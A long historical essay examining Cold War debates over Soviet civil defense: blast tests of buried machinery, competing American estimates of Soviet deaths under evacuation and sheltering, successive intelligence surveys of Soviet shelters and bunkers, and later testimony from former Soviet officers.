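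On August 25, 1976, the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, let Boeing bury some small machines near a 5-ton explosive charge at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The chain hoists and vacuum pumps were undamaged, and the adding machines still worked after a blast pressure of 300 psi. On October 6, in a test called DICE THROW, the agency set off the equivalent of more than 500 tons of TNT at White Sands. A large grinder at 200 psi had a dent in its lamp. A small motorcycle, buried at 600 psi beside a crater 200 feet wide, started after about five minutes of cranking, and someone drove it away.

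The blast crushed aluminum tubing next to the motorcycle because too little soil covered it. A calculator packed in metal shavings survived, but one packed only in earth did not. To find the method's limits, the engineers had deliberately buried some items too shallowly, but factory workers in a hurry might do so by accident.

Boeing concluded from these results that well-protected machines could survive a few hundred feet from a 40-kiloton explosion, or 2,000 feet from one megaton. This was partly an extrapolation, because a megaton pushes on the soil about 12 times as long as 500 tons does at the same peak pressure, by the usual rule that a blast wave's duration grows with the cube root of the explosive power. Still, the tests were good evidence that the Soviet technique was not absurd, and they improved on it.

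The blast tests did not show that Soviet factories had the shavings, grease and trained crews. Jones told the committee that if most factories had plans and materials, and had trained perhaps 5 percent of their workers, Soviet industry could protect itself in three days. If not, he expected it to need four to six weeks of concerted national effort. Boeing's report also raised the problem of keeping workers in a threatened city long enough to bury its machines, when they would be safer leaving.

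### Jones's estimates of Soviet deaths

Jones assumed that the Soviet Union would evacuate, strike American forces lightly, and then absorb an attack with all the weapons the United States had left. He favored the American side by assuming that the available submarines were at sea, the bombers were dispersed, and a large share of the land-based missiles survived. He also counted anyone who received 200 rads of radiation as dead, although about half of these people would only fall ill for a time. Assuming that the Soviet government carried out its plans, he estimated that 98 percent of the Soviet population would survive.

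His later calculations, from 1977, separate the effect of moving people from that of sheltering them. The Office of Technology Assessment included them in its 1979 comparison of the rival studies, which Atomic Archive reproduces. He estimated that an American attack would kill about 27 percent of the Soviet population if city dwellers walked away from the cities for a day and did not dig shelters, and about 4 percent if they did dig them. Under the full evacuation plan, the figures were 8 percent without protection from fallout and 2 percent with hasty shelters. The Soviet Union then had nearly 260 million people, so the estimates range from about 5 million to about 70 million dead.

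In this model, digging hasty shelters after one day's walk cuts deaths by a factor of almost seven, while completing the evacuation without digging cuts them by a factor of a little over three. The most important assumption is therefore that evacuees would have hasty shelters, which nobody could build in advance for most of them.

Jones also often said that America's surviving weapons could kill unprotected people in at most 3 percent of Soviet territory. Most of that territory was nearly empty, and 3 percent of it is about 260,000 square miles. In another answer to the committee, Jones gave the eleven largest Soviet cities evacuation zones with an average radius of 67 miles, which together cover only about 155,000 square miles. The lethal area could therefore be larger than all eleven zones combined, so limiting it to 3 percent of the country would not by itself protect people. The protection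 came from the shelters, which in Boeing's calculation reduced the lethal area to a third of 1 percent.

### Three government studies

Three official studies followed in 1978. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published the bleakest, *An Analysis of Civil Defense in Nuclear War*. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency estimated that evacuation might limit Soviet deaths to 25 to 35 million. If the United States targeted the evacuees, some 50 million might die. If it also used its reserve weapons against them and exploded its warheads on the ground, the toll would be 70 to 85 million. The agency assumed that one-third to two-thirds of the evacuees would have little protection from fallout, whereas Jones assumed that nearly all of them would shelter in good trenches.

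In its public study of the same year, the CIA simulated a single American strike on military and economic targets after a Soviet first strike. Its casualty figures combine the dead and the injured, so they aren't directly comparable with Jones's numbers. With a few hours' warning, the Soviet Union would suffer well over 100 million casualties, more than half of them deaths. Two or three days of preparation would cut casualties by more than half, mostly through evacuation. With a week or more, they would fall to the "low tens of millions," about half of them deaths.

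The third study was Presidential Review Memorandum 32 (PRM-32), the Carter administration's secret review of civil defense. *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* described the disputes behind it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, and had its summary attached. The reviewers modeled an all-out exchange in which both sides hit weapons as well as cities and industry. For the mid-1980s, they expected 80 to 90 percent of an evacuated Soviet population to survive at first, but only 35 to 65 percent of Americans, most of whom would still be at home.

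| Study and main assumptions | What the Soviet population does | Deaths | Deaths and injuries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 1976–77: American forces on full alert fire everything that survives a light Soviet first strike | Stays in the cities | 70–105 million without shelters, 50–85 million with them | Not given |
| | Walks out for a day, does not dig in | 27% (about 70 million) | Not given |
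| | Walks out for a day, digs in | 4% (about 10 million) | Not given |
| | Evacuates fully, no fallout protection | 8% (about 21 million) | Not given |
| | Evacuates fully, digs in | 2% (about 5 million) | Not given |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1978: a third to two-thirds of evacuees have little fallout protection | Evacuates, and the United States does not aim at evacuees | 25–35 million | Not given |
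| | Evacuates, and the United States aims at evacuees | About 50 million | Not given |
| | The same, with reserve weapons and ground bursts | 70–85 million | Not given |
| CIA, 1978: American forces on ordinary alert make one strike on military and economic targets; first month only | Has a few hours' warning | More than half of casualties | Well over 100 million |
| | Has two or three days | Down by more than half | Down by more than half |
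| | Has a week or more | About half of casualties | Low tens of millions |
| PRM-32, for the mid-1980s: all-out exchange, about a week's warning, 80% of city dwellers leave; immediate deaths only | Stays, not targeted | 35–40% | Not given |
| | Stays, targeted | 35–50% | Not given |
| | Evacuates, not targeted | 10–20% (25–55 million) | Not given |
| | Evacuates, targeted | 20–30% | Not given |

The PRM-32 summary gives inconsistent survival rates for Soviet citizens who stay put and are not targeted. Its table gives 60 to 65 percent, while its text gives 60 to 80 percent. Evacuation saves tens of millions of people if the table is right, but it might save hardly anyone if the true rate is 80 percent.

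Huntington used the midpoints, 85 percent of Soviet citizens surviving against 50 percent of Americans, to argue for a larger American program. But the reviewers attributed this gap mainly to the greater explosive power they expected Soviet forces to deliver, rather than to Soviet shelters and evacuation plans.

### A city of five million

Evacuation owes most of its effect to simple geometry. Suppose that five million people live spread evenly over a circle 10 miles in radius, and that a one-megaton warhead explodes in the air above it. The distance at which such a burst still produces 5 psi depends on its height, but 4.4 miles is a reasonable figure. If the whole 5 psi circle falls on the inhabited area, the share of people inside it is

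(4.4 ÷ radius of the inhabited area)²

Before evacuation, the 5 psi circle contains about 19 percent of the city's population, or 970,000 people. If everyone walks out until they are spread evenly over a circle with a 30-mile radius, the distance in Jones's one-day case, the radius triples and the density falls from about 15,900 people per square mile to about 1,770. The same 5 psi circle then contains about 2 percent of the population, or 108,000 people, one-ninth as many as before.

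The attacker can respond by firing more warheads. Even if the 5 psi circles could fit together without overlapping, the attacker would need at least six warheads to cover the original city and at least 47 to cover the larger area. Jones therefore had a strong argument when he told Proxmire that evacuation, unlike missile defense or big-city shelters, made the attacker's job more expensive than the defender's.

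These are numbers of people exposed to at least five psi, not numbers of deaths. That pressure wrecks ordinary houses, but many people inside the circle would survive it, especially in a trench, while fires and flying glass would kill some people outside it. Evacuees would also cluster along roads and railways and in villages, where a warhead could expose more of them than if they were spread evenly, as the example assumes. The example leaves out fallout because a warhead that explodes high in the air produces little of it nearby.

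### Fallout, retargeting and alerted forces

A warhead that explodes on the ground flattens a smaller area than one that explodes in the air, but it throws up radioactive dust. Boeing calculated that if the United States set off all its surviving weapons on the ground, lethal fallout might cover up to 15 percent of Soviet territory, five times the area in which blast, heat and direct radiation could kill unprotected people. This would halve the weapons' effectiveness against industry. The PRM-32 reviewers thought that bursts on or near the ground could kill another 15 million people in the Soviet Union.

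How many of those people would die depended on the trenches. Jones assumed that a hasty shelter would cut the radiation dose to one two-hundredth of the dose outside. He considered this cautious because his team had calculated one-thousandth. The CIA's analysts doubted that most evacuees would have such shelters at first. They wrote that most would start with about the protection of a rural basement or an inner room, and would need a week or so under ideal conditions to do much better.

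Some experimental evidence supported optimism. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that American families with tools and instructions could build an adequate shelter in 24 to 36 hours. But the Office of Technology Assessment noted that digging would be hard in frozen or muddy ground. The office also wrote, in a separate account of a strike on Soviet missile and bomber bases, that two weeks in a cold, damp hole with little food and makeshift toilets would make many people sick even in peacetime.

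Proxmire's committee asked Jones what would happen if the United States targeted evacuees by firing 2,500 submarine warheads, half of those available, at the eleven largest Soviet cities and the surrounding countryside. Jones assumed that 29 million people would be spread over the evacuation zones at 190 per square mile. For people in the simplest Soviet shelters, he put each warhead's lethal area at 2.5 square miles, so each would kill 475 people. All 2,500 would kill fewer than 1.2 million and leave the factories almost untouched.

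The arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on the 67-mile radius. If the 23 million city dwellers had got only 30 miles out, as in the one-day walk, their density would be about 740 per square mile. The same warheads would then kill about 4.6 million of them, roughly four times Jones's total, even though everyone had dug in. Without the trenches, the number would be far higher again, which largely explains the arms control agency's estimate of 50 million or more for an attack on the same kind of target.

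The PRM-32 figures are close to those of the arms control agency (ACDA). In that review, aiming at evacuees lowered Soviet survival from 80–90 percent to 70–80 percent, leaving roughly 50 to 80 million dead. Evacuation still helped, since only 50 to 65 percent would survive if the attacker aimed at people who had stayed at home. A reviewer objected to these estimates on the facing page of the CIA's copy of the National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, writing that "these are ACDA numbers," based on a much larger attack and without careful Soviet planning. The agencies apparently disagreed about the assumptions behind this one table.

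Timing could matter as much as targeting. The PRM-32 reviewers estimated that an attack halfway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people than one after it was complete. Proxmire asked why the United States would allow Moscow three days to evacuate. Jones agreed that American intelligence would notice an evacuation almost at once, but he thought attacking the evacuees would be suicidal, because it would kill the hostages on whom deterrence depended and an enraged Soviet Union would retaliate against American cities. He may have been right about what a president would choose, but a Soviet planner would have to consider that the president might choose otherwise.

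Evacuation would also give the Americans time to send more submarines to sea and disperse their bombers. The CIA's simulation left this out, keeping American forces on day-to-day alert even though the Soviets might spend a week emptying their cities. Its analysts warned that this was unrealistic and made the Soviet result look better than it should. Jones included alerted forces and still estimated far fewer deaths, so the alert rate can't explain his greater optimism. The better explanation is his confidence that the evacuation and the digging would go to plan. The arms control agency also considered alerted forces when it assessed blast shelters, which resist the pressure wave of a nearby explosion. It thought such shelters might cut deaths in the cities by a fifth, but that the extra weapons available after an alert could cancel the gain.

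### Factories as targets

Evacuation can move people away from a target, but not heavy industry. The PRM-32 reviewers expected damage to 70 to 90 percent of the industrial targets identified in each country, whatever the Soviets did about civil defense. McNamara's standard for assured destruction had required destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry and killing a quarter of the population. Civil defense might put the population requirement in doubt, but by these estimates the United States could still meet the industrial one.

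The Office of Technology Assessment explained why hardening does little to protect a factory that an attacker has specifically targeted. The attacker can explode the warhead lower, which raises the maximum pressure on the ground and only slightly reduces the area of moderate damage. With enough accuracy, the same method destroys even missile silos. Hardening is more useful when an attacker hopes to destroy several nearby buildings with one warhead. If each building can withstand more pressure, the attacker must use more or larger warheads, or accept that some of the less important buildings will survive.

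Boeing's own numbers allow a rough check. Its study of the Seattle area assumed a 1.2-megaton Soviet warhead that would land within 1,200 feet of its target half the time. The best-protected machines could survive about 2,000 feet from a one-megaton explosion. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, one of these Soviet warheads would destroy even those machines about nine times in ten. The typical American warhead in the same study was much smaller, at 100 kilotons, and less accurate, with half landing within 1,700 feet. If the survival distance is scaled down for the smaller explosion, one American warhead would succeed less than one time in five, and it would take four to get better than even odds.

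Given the American arsenal of the 1970s, Jones's case for hardening was therefore stronger than the claim that hardening is futile would suggest, but only for machines packed to Boeing's improved standard. He estimated that if machinery were protected by earth cover alone, to 40 psi, the 2,500 submarine warheads could destroy about half of the productive capacity of the eleven largest cities. Machines that survived would still need a roof, electricity, materials and someone who knew how to run them.

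He answered that the United States would run out of warheads before it ran out of targets. Its surviving weapons could cover no more than a few thousand aim points, and Boeing had found that Soviet factories were so spread out that destroying one complex would take eight times the explosive power needed to destroy an American complex with the same roof area. But this argument depended on how typical that layout was. The Office of Technology Assessment cited the Kama River truck plant as evidence that Soviet planners had chosen industrial efficiency over civil defense, in a passage available from Atomic Archive. The complex was as large as Manhattan and built about a fifth of all Soviet motor vehicles.

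Proxmire suggested attacking a few choke points instead, such as power plants, railways and ball-bearing works. Jones replied that analysts had looked for an "Achilles heel" in the Soviet economy without finding one, and that a detailed study of transportation hadn't found one either. Boeing's work on Seattle, however, found a weakness in fuel supply. Small machine shops were scattered through the area and would do quite well, but every fuel facility stood next to a primary target. Boeing concluded that fuel stocks would have to be more dispersed or stored in hardened underground sites to survive.

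### After the first month

The CIA's casualty estimates counted only people killed or injured by the explosions and early fallout in the first month, and the CIA did not try to assess long-term recovery. Its analysts admitted that they knew little about how a modern industrial society would function after a large attack. When the arms control agency complained that PRM-32 neglected what happened after 30 days, Huntington replied that any such judgment would have to be "90 percent conjecture."

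He had a point, because the later deaths depend on factors that blast calculations leave out. In its account of a large American attack, also available on Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment described a country short of antibiotics when radiation had weakened people's resistance to disease. Fuel shortages would hinder the harvest. The army, farms, factories and railways would all urgently need the same supplies, and officials would have to decide quickly, with little room for error. The office expected additional deaths as a result but could not say how many.

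The PRM-32 reviewers even disagreed about whether saving more people from the first explosions would help a country recover. Some argued that survivors were the most important resource for recovery. Others thought that a large number of survivors would soon exhaust the food and medical supplies, which could make recovery harder. In a chapter available on Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment discussed the American case and thought that a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy under favorable circumstances. Whether they did would depend on how well they could organize themselves.

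Boeing was the exception, since its study produced Jones's estimate that Soviet recovery would take two to four years. He based the estimate on a model of the whole economy and on how quickly countries had rebuilt after the Second World War. He pointed out that bridges in Hiroshima were open to traffic the day after the bomb. Representative Parren Mitchell told him that one bombed city could not be compared to an all-out nuclear offensive, and Jones acknowledged that Hiroshima could draw on a mostly intact economy around it. Jones also assumed there would be enough food. His recovery estimate is therefore much less secure than his blast results, though he presented both to Congress as findings of the same study.

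### From estimated deaths to Soviet confidence

The committee asked Jones whether Soviet leaders would accept millions of deaths to coerce the United States. He answered that 5 to 11 million deaths was "clearly a tolerable level," because the Russians had tolerated far greater losses before. But leaders whose country had endured such losses in an invasion would not necessarily risk them for a diplomatic gain. He could not determine from the calculation how the Politburo would weigh that choice, or whether it would expect 5 million deaths rather than the arms control agency's figure of 85 million.

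The CIA's analysts drew the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainties, writing that Soviet leaders "cannot have confidence" in the protection their civil defense would give them. This seems more plausible, since a cautious leader would worry about bad weather, a failed evacuation or a larger American attack. But the analysts were also inferring Soviet beliefs from American calculations, and they assumed that Moscow would find the uncertainties as troubling as they did. Settling the question would have required knowing which estimates the Soviet General Staff gave its political leaders, and whether those leaders believed them.

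## What American intelligence saw on the ground

American analysts used several sources to look for what the Soviet manuals described. Satellites photographed bunkers and factories. Emigrés talked about the shelters, drills and lectures at their old workplaces, and American listening posts sometimes picked up uncoded messages from construction crews. From 1976 to 1986 the intelligence agencies used this material in a series of joint studies. Their counts of civil defense staff and of leaders to be protected rose over the decade, but the agencies still doubted that the program could protect the economy.

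### The first survey, November 1976

Project Red Fortress contributed to the first of these studies. According to the memoranda released with Bush's letter, General Keegan brought in photo interpreters and regional specialists from the Air Force reserves, and the Army added its own analysts in August. In November the CIA and the other agencies finished a secret memorandum based on a six-month survey. They concluded that the Soviet program was "more extensive and better developed" than they had believed. They counted at least 50,000 full-time staff and had information on several hundred underground structures at industrial sites. They identified 36 grain bunkers, which could hold only a small fraction of the grain that ordinary stores outside the cities could hold.

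The analysts saw no crash effort. Moscow had put civil defense under military command in 1971 and had started building more command posts and city shelters around the same time, but the analysts found no major change after that. This partly answers Senator Proxmire, who had asked whether the Soviets had increased their effort or the Americans had only begun to notice it. The effort had increased, but some years before the alarm. When discussing costs, the analysts similarly warned against mistaking an old, undetected program for a new one.

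Some of the most alarming reports concerned underground factories. Informants described a plant in the Urals that made trucks and bulldozers above ground and armored vehicles below, and another near Kremenchug that built railway cars on the surface and amphibious tanks underneath. One informant reported an extensive underground facility at a shoe factory in Leningrad. The agencies could not confirm any of these reports. They had firm evidence of one underground plant, a nuclear-related installation near Krasnoyarsk, and recent evidence of what might be a power station under a cliff in Sevastopol.

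Even a clear satellite photograph might not show why something was built the way it was. A Soviet pamphlet praised the civil defense work at a Moscow ball-bearing plant, where workers had replaced wooden floors and roofs with concrete, buried the utility lines and dug wells. The analysts noted that in the United States some of this would count as ordinary modernization. In the new town of Naberezhnye Chelny, planners had made the main roads at least 85 meters wide. Civil defense writers recommended wide roads so that rubble would not block them, but wide roads are also useful for ordinary traffic.

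Other preparations left nothing to photograph. A former manager at a defense electronics plant said that in wartime the plant would move to a site that planners had surveyed but deliberately left untouched, so that nobody would spot it from the air. The staff would set up their machines in army tents and inflatable buildings and resume production in about two weeks. Because of his account, the analysts couldn't treat an empty field as proof that no plan existed, but nobody else reported such a scheme, so they had little reason to assume that a field hid one. They also pointed out that the Soviet manuals Western writers commonly called "plans" were only textbooks. The agencies had never obtained an actual civil defense plan.

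The agencies disagreed about what the program meant. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought that Soviet leaders saw it mainly as a "prudent hedge" against attack, and that it would not make them much more willing to risk a nuclear exchange. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force accepted the description of the program but judged it essential to a Soviet effort to fight and survive a nuclear war. They expected Moscow to use it to pressure NATO and Third World governments.

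### A study that officials hesitated to publish

In March 1977 Admiral Stansfield Turner, the new director of the CIA, wanted to release an unclassified paper on Soviet civil defense. His deputy, Admiral Daniel Murphy (1977), reported in *Release of 'The Soviet Civil Defense Program' as Unclassified* that reviewers from other agencies had serious reservations about publishing broad conclusions drawn from a quick look at fragmentary data. They also wanted to cut most of the shelter statistics, which they feared people would misuse.

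A much larger secret study, about 350 pages long, was in final draft by October. Huntington (1977), in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, told Brzezinski that somebody was bound to leak it. He thought its conclusions about Soviet beliefs would help the "relaxers" and its numbers would help the "alarmists". Those numbers included 117,000 full-time staff and an estimate that a week's preparation could hold Soviet deaths to between 5 and 10 million. He expected the findings to affect the debate over SALT and to produce demands for a bigger American program.

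Officials spent part of the winter arguing over a public version. The CIA's *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) records that they reworded sentences an opponent could quote out of context, and worried about headlines built on "2 billion dollars annually and 20 million casualties." They also expected Soviet commentators to focus less on the accuracy of the figures than on Washington's decision to publish them during arms talks, and to present the paper as a victory for opponents of SALT. The official who summarized the arguments for Turner advised against publishing, but the study came out in July 1978.

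### What the 1978 study counted

The earlier evidence on shelters had been weak. In an undated summary of joint work with the Defense Intelligence Agency, CIA analysts estimated that Soviet basements had about 90 million spaces that offered protection from fallout but little or none from blast. The summary apparently dates from around 1970, since the latest event it mentions is a training program begun in 1967. The analysts could not say how many blast shelters there were.

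By 1978 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 15,000 blast shelters, with room for 10 to 20 million people, or roughly 10 to 20 percent of those living in cities of more than 100,000. The upper figure is double the lower because the analysts allowed each person either one square meter or half a square meter. They took both allowances from Soviet manuals, so even this estimate of physical capacity depended partly on those texts. With the same allowances, shelters at key plants could hold 12 to 24 percent of the workers, or 24 to 48 percent of those who stayed if half the workforce left the city.

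The analysts were sure that further work would raise the shelter estimate. They had left out the subways because the authorities might need the trains for evacuation and nobody knew whether the tunnels had life-support systems. Moscow's stations and tunnels might hold another 17 to 34 percent of the city's people.

Leaders had the best protection. The CIA believed hardened command posts probably had enough space for almost all of about 110,000 people, including officials from the national level down to city governments, managers of key installations and civil defense staff. The full-time civil defense organization had more than 100,000 members, at least twice the minimum given in 1976. Applying General Altunin's guidelines for civilian units, the analysts calculated that more than 16 million people took part on paper, but they noted that many of them did very little.

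The cost estimate was easy to misuse. It put Soviet spending on full-time staff, military civil defense units and blast shelter construction at about 400 million rubles in 1976, less than 1 percent of estimated Soviet defense spending. The same items would have cost about $2 billion in the United States. Most of the difference came from wages. Staff accounted for about 40 percent of the cost in rubles but 70 percent in dollars, because each ruble spent on staff converted to almost $9 and each ruble spent on anything else to about $2.50. The dollar figure gives Americans a sense of the program's size, but it is a poor measure of the burden the Soviet government took on.

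The CIA could price only these three items, so the true total was higher. Still, if the program cost anywhere near this little, the spending is poor evidence that Soviet leaders counted on it, because a government can spend 1 percent of its defense budget on a precaution it isn't sure will work.

### What the analysts did not find

The Soviet books called for spreading industry out, but the 1978 analysts saw almost no sign of it. Soviet builders often put new plants beside old ones, expanded existing complexes, and filled the open spaces at fuel depots with more tanks. Productive capacity was growing proportionately faster at established sites than in new areas, which made industry more vulnerable. Jones had cited the spacing of new factories as evidence of Soviet preparation, but the CIA's analysts found no effort to put more distance between buildings. Boeing may still have been right that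 many Soviet complexes sprawled, since a country with plenty of land can build that way for reasons other than civil defense.

The analysts also found little evidence of a comprehensive program to harden industry. Soviet guidelines described such work as expensive and required it only where it made economic sense. Factory managers were reluctant to spend scarce money and labor on work that would not help them meet production targets. Soviet planners seemed to put more effort into preparing to shut down equipment quickly, which reduces fires and makes repairs easier but doesn't keep a targeted factory standing.

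The CIA also had no evidence that the Soviet Union had tested the most important part of its program, the evacuation of large cities, by actually moving a large city's residents. The Soviets had held many exercises for civil defense staffs and some small evacuations. The 1976 survey had described one of the more ambitious drills, held in 1975 in Lytkarino, a town of 40,000 near Moscow, where thousands of people took part and workers occupied the shelters. The Soviet government may have avoided a full rehearsal partly because it would have been expensive and would have frightened other countries.

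Many ordinary people did not take the training seriously. Nearly all emigrés agreed that the courses for city dwellers were poor and irregular, though most of those asked said the system would work in an emergency because people would obey orders. Enthusiasm could also cause problems, as in February 1976, when fire brigades in one republic's capital were so absorbed in a civil defense contest that they failed to answer real alarms.

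### Why the CIA did not expect bolder Soviet leaders

The 1978 analysts thought Soviet leaders "almost certainly" believed that the program would help their military operations and improve the country's chances of surviving a nuclear war. But the analysts did not think it would embolden those leaders "deliberately to expose the USSR to a higher risk of nuclear attack."

Their main reason was that Soviet leaders could not know whether an evacuation would go to plan or how large an American attack would be. The agencies had also said in the 1976 survey that Soviet planners, who were usually conservative, might rate their civil defenses lower than American analysts did.

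This argument is reasonable but narrower than it seems. The word "deliberately" means it does not exclude a war that nobody intended. The CIA also did not rule out the armed services' prediction that Moscow would push harder in disputes where it expected Washington to give way. Soviet leaders might do that without thinking it raised their risk of attack, so someone could accept the CIA's conclusion and still share the services' worry.

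### One set of figures, two conclusions

By 1983 both sides were using the CIA's figures, as Weinstein showed in his study for the Army War College. People who feared the program argued that the protected leaders and essential workers might sustain a long war and then rebuild the economy. They also quoted the finding that Soviet casualties might fall to the "low tens of millions." Skeptics replied that half a square meter to one square meter is very little space for a long stay. The Office of Technology Assessment had described part of the problem in 1979, in a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive. Some critics thought the alarmists were treating a guess about a plan as proof that the plan existed, and treating its existence as evidence that it would work.

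Weinstein sided with the skeptics. He cited researchers at Oak Ridge who considered ventilation the weakest part of the shelters, because people could suffocate or die of heat in a shelter that survived the blast. Evacuation would have to rely on railways that were mostly single-track and on fewer than 250,000 miles of paved road. Some 17 million people would have to walk 30 miles carrying two weeks of food and water, and he asked how small children and the sick would manage. The planners would also need empty trains in the right places when the army might want them to carry troops to Eastern Europe.

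Weinstein's more original argument concerned what Soviet leaders stood to lose. American policy was to target military and industrial sites, not civilians as such, so evacuation would do little to protect what the United States meant to destroy. Many missile fields, factories and ethnic Russians were in the same belt between Leningrad and Irkutsk, so Weinstein thought that even an attack on the missiles might kill Russians in disproportionate numbers and loosen their hold on the other Soviet nationalities and on Eastern Europe. A Politburo that cared most about keeping its state together would have good reason to avoid war, however many citizens might survive.

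That is plausible, but Weinstein acknowledged that this was only his opinion of what Soviet leaders believed. The alarmed camp could also fairly ask why Moscow kept paying for the program if its leaders thought it useless. Skeptics pointed to bureaucratic inertia and ideology. The CIA's low cost estimate suggests a simpler explanation, that the program was cheap enough to keep as insurance. Weinstein himself recommended a modest evacuation plan for the United States, although he did not think civil defense could make a nuclear war winnable. He expected Americans to flee the cities in a crisis anyway and thought the government should reduce the chaos.

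### Revisions in the 1980s

The agencies updated their work in 1981, 1983 and 1986. Some of their estimates rose a good deal.

| Estimate | November 1976 | July 1978 | February 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | At least 50,000 | More than 100,000 | About 150,000 |
| Civilian participants | Probably tens of millions, part-time | More than 16 million on paper | Probably more than 25 million |
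| Leaders to protect | No estimate | About 110,000 | About 179,000 |
| City dwellers with shelter space | No overall estimate | 10–20% | 11.2% |
| Yearly cost of the items that analysts could price | No estimate | 400 million rubles (three items) | 470 million rubles (four items) |

The larger number of leaders first appears in the CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983), a secret memorandum on how the Soviet government would keep running in a nuclear war. In 1978 the analysts had counted about 5,000 officials at the national and republic levels, and five years later they counted 30,500. Much of the increase seems to come from a broader definition, since the Soviet government is unlikely to have grown sixfold in five years.

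After learning more about the bunkers, the analysts now judged that two complexes near Moscow, at Sharapovo and Chekhov, were deeper, harder and much less vulnerable than they had thought. They estimated that the relocation sites they had found cost at least 1.5 billion rubles, and that all such sites built since the 1950s had cost between 8 and 16 billion. Most of that larger sum was extrapolated, and it doubled if the analysts assumed two sites for each group of leaders instead of one.

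Most of the leadership bunkers would not survive a direct attack, so the Soviets hid them. This was sensible, but it also encouraged American analysts to assume the worst, because they had to estimate how much they had missed and knew the Soviets were trying to mislead them.

In 1986 the CIA and its partners reported deep complexes under Moscow, linked by public and special subway lines, and a wider network of city command posts than they had suspected. They also thought the Soviets might have more underground production capacity than earlier estimates allowed, though they could not tell how much. But there was less shelter for ordinary people than the 1978 study had forecast. The forecast was that shelters would hold 15 to 30 percent of the urban population by 1985, and the new estimate was 11.2 percent. Only cities of more than a million people, at 16.9 percent, had reached the low end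 of the forecast range. The analysts expected the overall figure to be just 11.5 percent in 1994. In a war, about 92 million people in 331 cities might still have to evacuate.

The increase in cost also looks much bigger in dollars than in rubles. The measured items would have cost $4.5 billion in the United States in 1984, compared with $2 billion in 1976, but the ruble figure rose by less than a fifth, even with an extra item included. The analysts described spending as steady and thought that shelter construction and the activity of the military units had leveled off in the mid-1970s, about when the American alarm began.

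### How much of Keegan's case held up

General Keegan had argued that the Soviets were hardening their country against nuclear war on a massive scale. His claims could go well beyond those of his colleagues. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) describes how he tried from 1975 to persuade them that Moscow was pulling ahead in directed-energy weapons, and took the case to the public after he retired.

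Later evidence supported part of what he said about civil defense. In 1976 his office objected that the estimate of at least 50,000 full-time staff was about 15,000 too low, and later estimates were far higher than even his corrected figure. The bunkers for Soviet leaders also turned out to be deeper and more numerous than most analysts had believed. But he was wrong about the economy as a whole, because the agencies found that the Soviets protected selected key industries but did not harden factories generally. He was also wrong about the urban population, since nearly nine in ten city dwellers had no place in a shelter. The staff numbers and bunkers he was right about, like the hardened headquarters Team B had cited, are weak evidence of Soviet aims.

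### What the photographs could not settle

The agencies could check their estimates of bunkers, staff and money against new evidence, and they revised them in both directions, but they had no comparable check on what Soviet leaders believed. In 1986 most of them concluded that Soviet leaders considered their program credible and thought it gave them an advantage over the United States. The State Department, which had access to the same evidence, saw no sign that Soviet leaders expected more than a marginal contribution from the program.

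The majority relied on continued investment during years of tight budgets and on Soviet publications for domestic readers. Like Team B, it gave less weight to officials who played down the program when talking to Westerners. Steady investment does suggest that the leadership took civil defense seriously, but it could also mean that an established organization had simply kept its budget. The majority also acknowledged that Soviet leaders could not be certain how much protection they would get, and were probably no more confident than they had been in 1981.

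Relations with Washington had deteriorated badly since 1980, yet the analysts detected no new Soviet civil defense measures in response, which fits poorly with the idea of a country preparing to start a war. They cautioned that their current reporting was limited and that they might have missed something. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, a national estimate from the same period, acknowledges that it measured Soviet forces in terms familiar to Americans and that American analysts generally did not know "how the Soviets specifically would evaluate" their own capabilities.

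## What Soviet officials and archives later revealed

As the Soviet Union collapsed, some of the officers who had calculated its chances in a nuclear war became willing to talk. John G. Hines began interviewing them in 1990. He had commanded a U.S. Army company in West Germany, trained as a specialist on the Soviet Union, and worked among government analysts in Washington in the 1980s. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office compared American and Soviet military strength, sponsored the interview project, and the contractor BDM carried it out.

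The two-volume report *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compared the testimony with what American officials had believed at the time. Hines used the same interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995).

### The witnesses and their limits

The thesis includes interviews with 22 former Soviet officials and seven Americans. The most senior Soviet witness was Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988. General Andriian Danilevich, who gave the fullest testimony, had served on the General Staff for 26 years and directed the writing of its secret three-volume guide to strategy. Vitalii Tsygichko had built the General Staff's models of war in Europe, and Iurii Mozzhorin had run the missile industry's main research institute for 30 years.

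Hines tried, not always successfully, to ask everyone the same questions, to interview each man alone, and to return to the best informed over several years. Many of the men disliked tape recorders, so Hines and colleagues based some of the printed interviews on notes or on the interviewer's memory. Sometimes the interviewers got an answer only by saying something provocative. Soviet documents from after 1963 were still almost entirely closed, so Hines could rarely check a recollection against them.

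The witnesses disagreed even about whether the Soviet Union had deployed Dead Hand, a system meant to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. Two told Hines that it had. Two others, one of whom said he had helped design it, said it never went into service. The witnesses also disagreed about what their colleagues had thought. Akhromeev said that by the early 1970s even conservative generals saw no real military use for nuclear weapons. Asked how the leadership had come to that view, Danilevich answered, "Neither the Politburo nor the GS [General Staff] came to this conclusion."

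The interviews have other limits as evidence on civil defense. Hines lists none of the 22 men as an official of the civil defense organization, and none had sat on the Politburo. They talked mostly about missiles and war plans, and only occasionally about shelters. After the Cold War, retired officers also had an obvious reason to remember themselves as having always known that nuclear war was madness.

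### "The war cannot be won"

In June 1968 the Ministry of Defense held a council on whether to strengthen its missile silos. Mozzhorin argued almost alone for stronger silos, which would let missiles survive an American attack and then retaliate. Marshal Grechko, the defense minister, preferred to buy more missiles and fire them before American missiles arrived. Partway through Mozzhorin's talk, Grechko stood up and told him, "Don't scare us, we will not act according to your scheme."

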